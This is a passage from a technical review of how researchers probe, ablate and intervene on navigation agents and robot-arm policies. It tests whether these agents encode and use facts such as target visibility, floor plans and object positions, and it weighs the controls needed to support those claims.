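The sum runs over all M! orders in which the M units can be added. P is the set of units that come before unit i in a given order, and f(P) is the probe's expected output when only those units' values are known. A unit's credit is therefore the change in the probe's expected output when that unit is added, averaged over all orders.

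For two units, A and B, the probe's output might be 0.5 with neither, 0.7 with A alone, 0.6 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The credits add up to 0.4, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9. With 512 units, the number of possible orders has more than a thousand digits, but a fast algorithm exists for trees. To rank the units, Dwivedi and colleagues averaged the size of each unit's value over all validation samples. A few units usually received most of the credit.

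In the ObjectNav agent, unit 402 tended to be high when the way ahead was blocked, and unit 10 tended to be high when the target was visible. In one episode with a bowl as the target, unit 10 was negative when the agent faced the bowl from about 3 m away and positive from about 1 m. AI2-THOR labels an object "visible" only within a limited distance, so unit 10 could equally encode nearness.

Shapley values also measure how much the probe relies on each unit, which may differ from how much the agent does. If two units carry the same information, the trees may use mostly one of them, and the other will have a Shapley value near zero even if it is the one the agent uses.

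### Removing the units

To test whether the agents used these units, Dwivedi and colleagues applied an activation intervention called ablation. They fixed each chosen unit at its average value over the training episodes while the agent navigated. In the ObjectNav agent, ablating the 10 units most relevant to target visibility lowered SPL more than ablating 50 random units did. Ablating more of the visibility units also lowered the success rate. Ablating reachability units lowered SPL less and raised the success rate, perhaps because the agent explored more.

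In the PointNav agent with the small encoder, removing 50 reachability units had almost no effect. Removing the 50 units most relevant to distance from the start reduced success and SPL almost to zero, and episodes ran to the 500-step limit. Six of these 50 units explained the result. They were also among the top 50 for distance to the target, and removing them alone caused a drastic drop in performance. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the agent keeps track of how far it has come, especially since the unit ranked most relevant to distance from the start hardly varied at all.

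The agent's distance from the start could be decoded more accurately from the trained network than from untrained ones, and ablating the units that encoded it ruined the agent's navigation. Neither result showed that the agent used this distance. Ablating a unit removes everything it encodes, including information the experimenter hadn't considered.

Dwivedi and colleagues also removed units that were irrelevant to every fact they had found encoded in the agents. Removing half of these units lowered the PointNav agent's success rate from 0.879 to 0.578, and its SPL from 0.714 to 0.314. The ObjectNav agent's success rate fell only from 0.455 to 0.419. Part of the PointNav loss may come from disturbing so many units at once. However, the researchers concluded that they had probably missed facts that the agents needed, which can happen because probes detect only facts that researchers have labeled.

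### Object and action states in OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robot arms. They described each scene with yes-or-no statements, such as "bowl 1 is on plate 1" or "the gripper holds bowl 1", and wrote functions to check these against the simulator. There were 224 statements about objects and 12 about actions, including what the arm should move towards next. A symbolic reasoning program could use the decoded statements to monitor the robot and detect contradictions, such as statements that place a bowl both on the plate and in the drawer.

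The researchers ran OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Spatial until they had five successful episodes of each. At every step they recorded 33 hidden states of 4,096 numbers, one from the initial embedding and one from each of the 32 transformer layers. For each of the 33, they trained one linear probe for objects and another for actions, 66 in all. Training and test frames came from different episodes. They also dropped any statement that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, because a constant guess would almost always be right.

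The probes' accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers. They did about equally well on every layer except the initial embedding, where they did much worse. Lu and colleagues had instead expected to find facts about objects in earlier layers and facts about actions in later ones.

The lack of a pattern probably reflects the data more than OpenVLA, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from two black bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always put a bowl on the plate. Because the arm's next destination is the plate whenever the gripper holds a bowl, a probe that could detect only a closed gripper would also do well at predicting where the arm should go. An accuracy of 0.90 is also not necessarily high. A statement that is true in 5% of frames passes the filter, and a probe that always predicted "false" would be right about it 95% of the time. An AUC, or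 the accuracy of a constant guess beside each score, would have been easier to interpret.

### LIBERO-Probing

*Spatial Forcing* (2025) reports that attempts to decode depth (the distance from the camera to each part of the scene) from the visual embeddings of VLAs showed that the embeddings lack spatial information. This need not contradict Lu and colleagues, because if the ramekin never moves, a probe can learn that it is behind the plate without using depth information.

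*Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-Probing, a set of probing tasks that avoids some of these problems. Each LIBERO task comes with 50 demonstrations, many of which start from nearly identical layouts. The researchers chose five varied demonstrations per task by starting with one and repeatedly adding the demonstration whose simulator state was furthest from those already chosen. They trained the probes on 610 demonstrations of 122 tasks and tested them on 40 demonstrations of 8 other tasks. The probes learn to recognise 52 categories, 51 kinds of object and the background, and the test tasks add no new ones.

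The simulator rendered every demonstration again from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, and recorded the correct answers for three probes:

| Probe | What it predicts | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Distance from the camera in each part of the image | Relative error |
| Segmentation | Which of the 52 categories each pixel belongs to | Share of pixels correct |
| Correspondence | Where a point seen by one camera appears in the other | Error in pixels |

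The depth and segmentation probes apply the same weighted sum to every patch of the image, then enlarge the result to full size. The correspondence probe turns the patches of both views into lists of 256 numbers and searches a 16 by 16 grid for the best match. The probes are deliberately weak, so their accuracy has to come mostly from the frozen VLA's representations.

Zhu and colleagues used the suite to compare ways of teaching a VLA about space. Spatial Forcing trains the VLA's features to match those of a network built for 3D reconstruction. Their own method, RIGID, trains the VLA to match only the relations between image patches, such as which patches correspond across two views. RIGID's features did better on both the geometric and the semantic probes, although the two methods had the same average success rate, 98.5%, on ordinary LIBERO tasks.

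The probes read layer 24, where both methods apply their extra training signal, so the comparison shows how well the training worked at that layer but not whether later layers use the result. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. In altered versions of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, with changes such as a moved camera, RIGID succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for a version that matched features directly. However, the two training methods change much else in the network besides how it represents depth.

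### From decodable to learned

Even if a probe can decode a fact from an agent's hidden states, it takes further evidence to conclude that the agent learned the fact, and more still to conclude that the agent uses it. There are specific reasons to doubt each inference, and most of them can be tested with a standard control.

| Doubt | Control |
|---|---|
| The score is luck | Train the same probe on shuffled labels |
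| The probe learned the answer by itself | Train the same probe on a control task |
| The answer was already easy to read from the input | Probe the input, or cut off one sensor |
| The fact was there before the agent learned to act | Probe an untrained network, or the backbone before robot training |
| The probe decodes a related fact | Vary the two facts independently |
| The agent does not use the fact | Remove it, and compare with removing something random |

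*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task, in which the experimenter gives each input an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, only the probe itself can have learned them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high accuracy on the real task may reflect the power of the probe if selectivity is low. Hewitt and Liang found that, on one grammatical task, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

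A control task can overturn a probing result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a neural-network probe for the colours of objects in a language model. The right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses 82.4% of the time, compared with 88.2% on the control task. The control probe did at least as well in all six models tested. For an embodied agent, the experimenter could create a control task by giving every spot on the floor a random label. This control is useful only when the probe's training and test data include the same spots. Memorised labels cannot help the probe in a new building, which is another reason to hold out whole buildings for testing.

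*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the hidden states of a deterministic network cannot contain information that was absent from its complete input. If a camera image shows a mug, the mug's position is already in the pixels. The network can make that position easier to read, or retain it after the mug has left the view. Any comparison between a hidden state and the input therefore depends on how powerful the probe is.

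Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, applied several of these controls when testing whether OpenVLA's hidden states predict how the scene will change. Their probes had to predict the change in the scene's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the scene before the main network processes it, over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. In 400 LIBERO episodes, the best probes reached an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead, and they did better than probes trained on the embedding alone. All 123 probes with a positive R² also beat versions trained on shuffled labels, and an early checkpoint of OpenVLA showed little of the effect.

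Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, meaning knowledge of how the world changes, but the controls don't quite support this. In 12 of the 16 combinations of task suite and time span, the best probe received the embedding as well as the hidden state, so the hidden states add something to the embedding but may not be better on their own. Shuffling individual frames also makes chance performance look worse than it is, because neighbouring frames are so similar. Most importantly, OpenVLA chooses the arm's next movement. If the hidden state contains a plan to move left, a probe can predict that the arm will soon be further left, even if the network has learned no physics.

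One remedy is to give the probe the movement separately. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, observe that most VLA probes read static quantities, such as the height of a mug now, whereas a robot needs to know how high the mug would be after a given movement. They propose a probe of the form

future value ≈ λ · γ(u)

where λ is the hidden state and the weights γ(u) depend on a candidate movement u. They proved that, for a broad class of physical systems, some representation exists from which such a probe can predict the future to any desired precision. The proof doesn't imply that a trained VLA has one. In tests on a version of OpenVLA, however, their linear probe was competitive with much more flexible ones.

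An agent may not have learned a decoded fact by acting, because much of a VLA comes from a network already trained on a large number of images. In *ALPS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decoded the positions of movable objects in LIBERO from image encoders that had no robot training, including their own, which was trained only on still images and text. Their probe was fairly large, with 2.5 million parameters, and took the last 16 frames as input. Still, finding an object's position in a VLA is weak evidence that the VLA learned it from robot data.

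A fairer test compares the same backbone before and after robot training. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how much of a task remained, measured as the fraction of the episode's time left. The R² was 0.83 on π0.5 and 0.69 on PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0.5 is built on. Most of the signal was therefore available without robot training, and training added to it.

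π0.5's extra 0.14 might come from learning to act or simply from familiarity with the tasks, since it had trained on demonstrations of them and PaliGemma had not. Robometer is a vision-language model that learns to judge progress from robot videos and doesn't produce actions. After extra training on videos of the same tasks, it reached 0.76, between PaliGemma and π0.5. This suggests that learning to act matters, as Bhardwaj and colleagues argue, although Robometer saw far fewer examples of the tasks than π0.5 did.

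Information about the action itself seems to depend more on robot training. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) tries to decode the demonstrated action from each layer with a linear probe. A backbone that stayed frozen during robot training gained no action information, while with the best training method the probe reached an R² of 0.60 at layer 22. This is not very surprising, because a network that learns to output actions has to compute them somewhere.

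### From learned to used

An agent may have learned a fact and still not act on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, for instance, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) could decode the instructed object from robot policies that mostly reached for a different one. The same gap appears in language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the hidden states of the language model BERT. How much worse BERT became at predicting words did not correlate with how well a probe could decode the removed property.

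A later refinement of the method, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), sets out the full test:

1. Check that the hidden state contains the information.
2. Remove it and see whether performance falls.
3. Check that performance falls by more than it does after removing the same amount of random information.
4. Put the information back and see whether performance recovers.

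iSEE covered the first three steps, with random units as the comparison, but did not restore what it had removed. It also removed whole units, whereas amnesic probing removes only the part of the hidden state from which a probe can decode the property. Applied to the PointNav agent, this might have left most of the distance to the target intact while removing the distance from the start.

The two facts can be separated only to the extent that they vary independently. If the agent always gets closer to the target as it leaves the start, removing one distance removes much of the other, and the experimenter needs episodes in which the two distances vary independently. An embodied agent's next image can also restore the removed information, so the removal has to be repeated at every step, as it was in iSEE. An alternative is activation injection, which replaces the hidden state with one from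 another episode, so that the agent carries a different fact rather than none.

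## Whether navigation agents build maps in memory

Most of the facts that Dwivedi and colleagues decoded from navigation agents were local, such as whether the next spot ahead was free. The claim that an agent's memory holds a map of the building is a bigger one. In this report, "map" means a spatial representation of the surroundings that supports shortcuts, as in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023).

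Two simpler things can look like a map from the outside. One is a remembered route, a record of a path already taken. The other is a rule, such as "keep the wall on your left", which can get an agent round an obstacle without any knowledge of the building. Suppose someone walks from a front door to a bedroom and wanders into a dead-end bathroom on the way. A second trip from the same door would show the difference:

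| What guides the walker | Second trip |
|---|---|
| A wall-following rule | The same path, bathroom included |
| A remembered route | The same path, bathroom included |
| A map | Straight to the bedroom, perhaps across a floor the walker has never crossed |

The use of shortcuts as a test for maps in memory comes from research on animals. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) cites Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats could reason about shortcuts in a way that a purely reactive agent cannot. In a 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

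Some neuroscientists define a cognitive map more strictly. Under John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's definition, an animal with a cognitive map can reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is, and particular cells in the hippocampus make this possible. Wijmans and colleagues do not claim that their agents meet this standard.

### An agent that senses only its own motion

The researchers trained agents without cameras because an agent with a camera might navigate by landmarks. Each agent is a cylinder, 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall, that does PointNav in Habitat. Its inputs are the target's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and the remaining distance to the target, which is capped at 0.5 m and used to decide when to stop. It has no sense of touch. Its memory is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units, with two stored values per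 unit, for a total of 3,072 numbers.

During training, the agent received rewards for getting closer to the target along the shortest walkable path and for stopping there. It trained for about 2 billion steps in scans of 483 real buildings, and the researchers tested it on 1,008 episodes in 18 others. The scans are realistic, but only their floor plans affect a blind agent. The position sensor and motors are also noise-free, so the agent always has its exact position and has to find only the obstacles.

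| Agent | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Idealised wall-following algorithm | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera, trained on more buildings | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The earlier blind agent that Savva and colleagues trained succeeded in only 62% of episodes, in a different set of buildings. The new agent had up to 2,000 steps to reach the target, four times the usual limit, which gave it plenty of time to recover from a wrong turn.

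The wall-following algorithm heads straight for the target until it hits an obstacle, then follows the wall until it gets past. The hardest part is choosing whether to turn left or right at the wall. Wijmans and colleagues supplied the better direction every time, and the blind agent still took more efficient paths than the algorithm.

The blind agent follows walls, spending most of a typical episode near one. This seems to be a response to unfamiliar buildings. When the researchers trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents learned nearly perfect shortest paths and didn't follow walls, but they failed completely in any other building.

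The agent beat the algorithm, but it might still have been following a better rule, such as leaving the wall at a moment that tends to work in ordinary houses. To find out whether the agent had a map, the researchers had to examine its memory.

### Collisions, and how far back the memory reaches

To follow a wall without a sense of touch, an agent must infer when it has hit something. If it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual, it has probably collided. A linear probe on the hidden state identified collisions with 98% accuracy, and a probe restricted to ten of the 3,072 values reached 96%. Those ten values formed four clusters when plotted in two dimensions, one for collisions, one for free forward moves and two for turns.

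The researchers compared the 98% accuracy only with random guessing, not with always giving the more common answer. Detecting a collision is also not very demanding, because the agent needs to remember only its last position. The probe alone doesn't show that the agent uses these ten values.

Building a map requires a much longer memory. To measure how far back the agent's memory reached, the researchers reset the hidden state to zeros at every step and rebuilt it from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the target. Its performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, when the memory covered an average of 89 m of travel.

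A hidden state rebuilt this way is unusual for the agent, because it corresponds to an episode that began k steps ago and included moves the agent might not have chosen from there. The researchers therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory limit. At a given limit, these agents did better than the original agent with a rebuilt hidden state, but even at 256 steps, the longest limit the researchers could feasibly train, they didn't match the unrestricted agent. The agent clearly benefits from remembering events hundreds of steps in the past, though the figure of 1,000 is less certain. It could still be remembering a route rather than a map.

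### Transplanting a memory

The main experiment is a version of Menzel's, with one agent in the place of the person and another in the place of the chimpanzee:

1. The first agent travels from a start S to a target T in a building that is new to both agents.
2. The researchers copy its final hidden state.
3. They place a second agent at S, facing the way the first agent faced when it stopped, and load the copied hidden state into its memory.
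4. The second agent, which has the same sensors and architecture as the first, travels to T.
5. The researchers compare how efficient the two paths were.

The second agent has its own weights. It learned to navigate in the training buildings, starting each episode with a memory from the first agent, so it could learn to read such memories. The first agent received no reward for the second's success, so its training did not encourage it to make its memory useful to the second.

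The second agent reached an SPL of 85.0%, against 62.9% for the first. This comparison overstates the benefit of the transplant because the second agent's score excludes the 5% of episodes in which the first agent never reached the target. Excluding them from the first agent's score as well would raise it to about 66%.

A fairer comparison is with other second agents that trained in the same way but started with different memories. One group started with a memory of all zeros, and the other with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the first agent's path. The agents with the trained memory beat both groups by about 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success. The control groups must therefore have scored about 72% SPL, so roughly 9 of the 22 points between the first and second agents did not come from the transplanted memory.

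The 13-point effect is still substantial. Although Dwivedi and colleagues' untrained networks had retained some information about free space, the untrained network's memory here was no more useful than an empty one. The first agent had therefore learned to store whatever helped the second.

The transplanted memory worked equally well for the return trip from T to S, so it isn't just a list of turns to repeat. This result doesn't rule out a list of positions, which would work in both directions. In another test, the researchers switched off the second agent's position sensor, leaving it only the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. The agent could still often complete trips of up to 5 m. The return trip was easier because the agent could make progress by turning round and walking forward.

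### Shortcuts or just fewer detours

The second agent could have shortened its path by skipping the first agent's detours or by crossing floor the first agent had never crossed. Of the 216 episodes the researchers labelled by hand, 62% contained at least one detour, a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop. The average detour took 101 steps and covered 8 m.

To measure how many of the first agent's loops the second agent skipped, the researchers averaged the distance from each point on the first path to the nearest point on the second, then subtracted the same average taken in the other direction. A loop that only the first agent walked raises the first average but not the second. The difference was 0.52 m with the trained network's memory, 0.23 m with the untrained network's memory and 0.21 m with an empty memory.

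An agent can skip loops without much of a map. If its memory records positions, it can drop everything between two visits to the same position. The evidence that the second agent also crosses floor the first agent did not is weaker. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 m on return trips, while a single forward step is 0.25 m. The researchers' example is an agent that cuts diagonally across a room where the first one followed two walls, which is a real shortcut but a small one. They give these distances only for agents with the trained memory, so it is unclear how far an agent with an empty memory would have strayed from the same path.

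Because the second agent trained on such memories, the transplant works rather like a probe. It shows that a network can learn to find shorter paths from the information in the first agent's memory. The experiment leaves open whether the first agent, whose own episode ends when it reaches the target, would take those paths itself.

### Drawing the floor plan from memory

Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode the floor plan directly. They trained a convolutional network to turn the agent's final hidden state into a grid of 96 by 96 cells, each marked free or blocked, and tested it in new buildings. The decoder had to predict only the area within 2.5 m of where the agent had been.

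They scored the result by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true plans divided by the total area they cover together. The average was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network. For two plans of equal area, these scores mean that about half and about a fifth of each plan overlaps the other, respectively. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

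The agent had never touched that second wall, so the decoder must have supplied it from what it had learned about how houses are laid out. Wijmans and colleagues accept this and describe the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for such predictions. The decoder for the untrained network could learn the same facts about houses, so these facts alone can't explain the 20-point gap.

But a remembered route might explain why a decoder can draw a floor plan from the agent's hidden state. From the agent's path, a decoder could mark the visited places as free, add some floor on either side and estimate where the walls are. A useful control would be to give a decoder the list of visited positions instead of the hidden state. If it drew equally good plans, the memory would need to contain only the path to explain the result.

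### What happens to the detours

The agent's memory certainly contains its past path, at least roughly. Another decoder used the hidden state to estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier, with an average error of 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m when the researchers gave it a hidden state from a different episode. The decoder could also predict the agent's position about ten steps ahead. Its longer forecasts failed when the agent had to turn back, which makes sense because an agent that could foresee a dead end would avoid it.

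Positions on detours were harder to recover than positions on the rest of the path. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what matters for reaching the target. In their view, this partly explains why the second agent takes shorter paths.

This explanation fits a route with the detours removed at least as well as it fits a map, because a full map would include the bathroom and mark it as a dead end. The decoder's errors could also arise because decoders tend to predict typical paths when the evidence is unclear, and typical paths don't contain loops. The second agent's behaviour doesn't show whether the memory lost the bathroom or recorded it as a dead end, because the agent would skip it in either case.

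### Agents with a depth camera

If navigation encourages agents to build maps, agents that can see should build better maps than blind agents do. The researchers applied the same floor-plan decoder to a DD-PPO agent with a depth camera, using only Gibson buildings. They also scored the decoder by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on free cells and on blocked cells, so guessing gives 50%.

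| Agent and measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent, intersection over union | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth agent, intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Depth agent, balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The two measures gave conflicting results on whether training helped the depth agent, and Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence either way. The transplant could not help answer the question, because depth agents already take nearly the shortest path, which leaves a second agent almost no room to improve. The researchers suggest that a sighted agent might keep a sparser map, such as a network of places and the connections between them, and get the details from its camera.

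They conjecture that maps emerge only when the learning problem has no easier solution. An agent with a depth camera can see a table and avoid it, but a blind agent that has bumped into one must remember where it was.

In *Learning with a MOLE*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument and base a training method on it. An agent can learn to avoid an obstacle either by reacting to the current image or by consulting a memory built from earlier images. They expect training to favour reacting, because information that is useful for only one step need not stay in memory, and because the training signal for a long memory weakens as it passes back through many steps.

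For part of the training in Bono and colleagues' method, a sighted agent moves through a building and stops at intervals. At each stop, the software passes the agent's current memory to a blind helper, which receives no images and must use that memory to walk to several nearby points. The researchers discard points that the helper could reach by walking almost straight. Training then adjusts the sighted agent's memory so that the helper's moves match the shortest paths. The researchers report that the helper's blindness is important, that the resulting memory captures where the agent can go more than what the scene looks like, and that it improves navigation on a physical robot.

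This supports the idea that removing sight forces a network to store the layout. It doesn't directly test why the depth agent's memory yielded no clear floor plan, because the method also changes the agent's training by adding shortest paths to imitate. A direct test would train otherwise identical agents with progressively worse cameras and try to decode a floor plan from each agent's memory. No later study seems to have done this. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against a strong version of the conjecture. It reports that the memory of a physical robot with a camera and range sensors contained information about scene structure and explored areas.

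### How long an ObjectNav agent's memory can last

ObjectNav gives an agent more reason to remember where it has been, because it must search for its target. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) studied agents in Matterport3D scans, which provide realistic images apart from scanning defects. The agents had a colour and depth camera, a position sensor, and a label for the category of each pixel. With correct labels, the agent they studied most closely succeeded in more than half of its validation episodes. It failed in some of the others because it circled through the same places.

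The time elapsed in the episode and the largest share of the view that the target had filled so far could be decoded with linear probes, though not very precisely. The probes recovered little about which room the agent was in, how long it had spent there or how far away the target was. Dwivedi and colleagues could decode the target's distance from their ObjectNav agent, but they used more flexible, tree-based probes and smaller, simpler rooms.

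Ye and colleagues also analysed how the memory changes over time. They looked for fixed points, hidden states that the network's update leaves almost unchanged. Near a fixed point, the update is approximately linear:

Δhₜ₊₁ ≈ J · Δhₜ

Here Δh is the displacement from the fixed point and J is the matrix of the update's derivatives. Each step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector of J by its eigenvalue λ. If λ is 0.5, the displacement shrinks to about a thousandth in ten steps, so a fact stored in that direction soon disappears. If λ is 0.99, about 90% of it remains after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

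A direction's time constant is the number of steps after which 37% of a perturbation along it remains. Ye and colleagues sampled 50 fixed points for each memory and counted the directions with time constants above ten steps. They call this count the memory span, although it measures how many things the network could retain, not how long it could retain them.

Each agent had several GRUs side by side, most with an extra prediction task during training. The task determined the memory span fairly consistently across six agents. GRUs that had to predict how many new places the agent would enter over the next 16 steps had the largest spans. To do this perfectly, a network would have to remember everywhere the agent had been. GRUs with other tasks had smaller spans than those with no extra task.

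This suggests that a memory for visited places develops when training requires one. But the analysis measures only memory capacity, and a network with many slow directions might use them to store a map, a route or the time. In simpler networks, researchers have identified the computation from the arrangement of the network's fixed points, such as a ring that stores a direction. Ye and colleagues could not identify such an arrangement because their networks' states varied in too many dimensions.

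The agents that could tilt their cameras spent most of their steps looking at the floor, although looking ahead would have given them a better chance of spotting a distant target. Ye and colleagues propose that they did this because a plain view disturbs the memory less. Consistent with this, abrupt changes in the input coincided with abrupt changes in the hidden state in most of the GRUs. If the proposal is right, another possible reason depth agents lack a floor plan is that a constant stream of detailed images makes a map harder to maintain, even when it would be useful.

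### Repeated attempts at the same maze

In Wijmans and colleagues' transplant, a different network had to learn to use the first agent's memory. Jin and Jia (2025) avoided this in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* by having one agent attempt the same maze repeatedly. When it reached the goal, they returned it to the start without resetting its memory.

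Their environment is by far the simplest discussed here. Each maze is a flat 10 by 10 grid with about 30% of its cells blocked, and the agent sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it. The agent has a 128-unit GRU and can move in four directions. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time, and its later attempts were usually shorter than its first. On the last attempt, its path scored 0.92 for optimality, where 1 is the shortest possible path.

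To compare the agent's memory with its behaviour, Jin and Jia converted each path into a small blurred picture. They then searched for weighted sums of hidden units that correlated as closely as possible with weighted sums of pixels. The first ten pairs of sums had correlations above 0.8. In one control, they randomised most of the hidden state but constrained part of it to produce particular actions. The first few pairs still correlated strongly, but the later ones correlated less. Some of the correlation is therefore expected, because the hidden state determines the agent's moves and those moves make up the path.

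They also tested whether these parts of the memory affected behaviour. Normally, agents most often took about 250 steps to settle on a successful route. The researchers changed the hidden state in three ways:

| Change to the hidden state | Most common time to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| None | About 250 steps |
| Load a hidden state that goes with the best path | About 50 steps |
| Load it, but randomise everything except the highly correlated part | About 50 steps |
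| Load it, but randomise the highly correlated part | About 250 steps |

The highly correlated part of the memory contains the information that makes the agent faster. When Jin and Jia randomise this part, the agent loses only the benefit of the loaded state and returns to its normal speed, although they describe this as a collapse in performance.

They say the agent has learned a world model that includes direction, distance and the layout of obstacles. But the hidden state they loaded came from the best path through the maze, and the agent then had to travel that path, so a remembered route would have worked just as well. They also found that experienced agents settle into stable cycles, in which position and hidden state repeat together on every lap, but an agent that had memorised a route would do the same. A better test would be to load the same hidden state and then move the goal or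 block the best path. An agent with a map should find another short way round, while an agent with only a route would have to start exploring again.

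## Changing the scene to test what an agent relies on

A scene intervention is a deliberate change to the simulated world that leaves the agent unchanged. For example, researchers might block the best path through a maze to see whether the agent finds another route. Much of the recent work on scene interventions concerns robot arms. Researchers want to know whether an arm goes to the object named in its instruction or to the place where that object usually is.

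### Watching and intervening

Suppose a policy learned to pick up a can of soup from demonstrations in which the can always stood in the same place. The rules "reach for the can" and "reach for that place" predict the same movement whenever the can is there, so no number of such episodes can show which rule the policy follows.

If the can's position varies naturally across episodes, it may be confounded with other features of the scene. For example, if the can stands on the left in kitchens with dark worktops and on the right in the others, a policy that responds only to the worktop will seem to follow the can. An experimenter can rule this out by moving the can and leaving the worktop unchanged. Because the experimenter chose the can's position, nothing else in the scene can have determined both that position and the arm's movement, so the intervention supports a causal claim that a correlation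 across episodes does not.

In a simulator, each changed episode can have an unchanged twin with the same starting state and random numbers. The average effect over n pairs is

effect = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the arm's end point in the original scene and yᵢ′ is its end point in the changed one.

If the experimenter moves the can 15 cm to the right, the first rule predicts that the end point will shift by 15 cm, and the second predicts no shift. An average measured shift of 3 cm favours the second rule, but two different policies could produce it. One might shift by 3 cm every time, perhaps because a camera on the wrist corrects its aim slightly at the end. The other might reach the can's new position in one episode out of five and end at the old position in the rest. The experimenter has to look at the individual end points to tell these policies apart.

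### Ways to change the scene

| Design | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Move | The target stands elsewhere and its old place is empty | Does the arm follow the target or return to the old place? |
| Swap | The target trades places with another object | The same, but with something to grasp at the old place |
| Remove | The target is gone | Does the arm reach anyway? |
| Replace | A different object stands in the target's place | Does the arm respond to what the object is? |
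| New instruction | Only the words | Does the arm respond to the request or to the scene? |
| Crossing | Several instructions in each of several scenes | How much of the behaviour depends on each? |

Removing the target leaves the policy with no correct action, and its demonstrations never included a missing can. If the gripper closes anyway, the can's presence evidently isn't needed to trigger the grasp, though the policy's hidden state might still encode that the can is missing.

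Changing the instruction has the fewest side effects, because the first camera image stays identical. It works only if the scene allows more than one task, so it can't be used when the soup is the only object on the table.

### Moved and missing objects in LIBERO

LIBERO is a good candidate for such tests because its standard evaluation is so close to its training data. It uses the same tasks, with the objects shifted by amounts that are hard to see. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes. It altered the objects' colours, textures, sizes and positions, reworded the instructions, asked for different tasks and changed the background. It tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 episodes per task.

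OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all scored high on the standard tasks, but moving the objects or changing the task reduced their success rates to nearly zero in most cases. On LIBERO-Goal, one of the benchmark's four main suites, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of episodes after the objects had moved, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none. In a separate test of increasing displacements, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, while π0.5 continued to have some success up to about 0.4.

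In individual episodes, a policy told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of soup that the researchers had put in its place. When they removed the salad dressing, the policy closed its gripper where the bottle normally stands. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorised action sequences and layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger benchmark from many of the same researchers, describes the same kinds of failure but notes that they do not by themselves establish memorisation. This caution seems right. A success rate of zero shows that the position matters, but it does not show whether the arm went to the old place or reached the right object and dropped it.

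An agent can choose the right object and still fail the task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded which object the gripper first closed on. When SmolVLA, a small open model, was run on LIBERO-Spatial with the objects moved, the gripper first closed on the requested bowl in 88.8% of episodes, but the model never completed the task. Judged by its success rate alone, it would have seemed unable to find the bowl.

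Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks and tested ten models. Two of them illustrate the range, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT success | π0 success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
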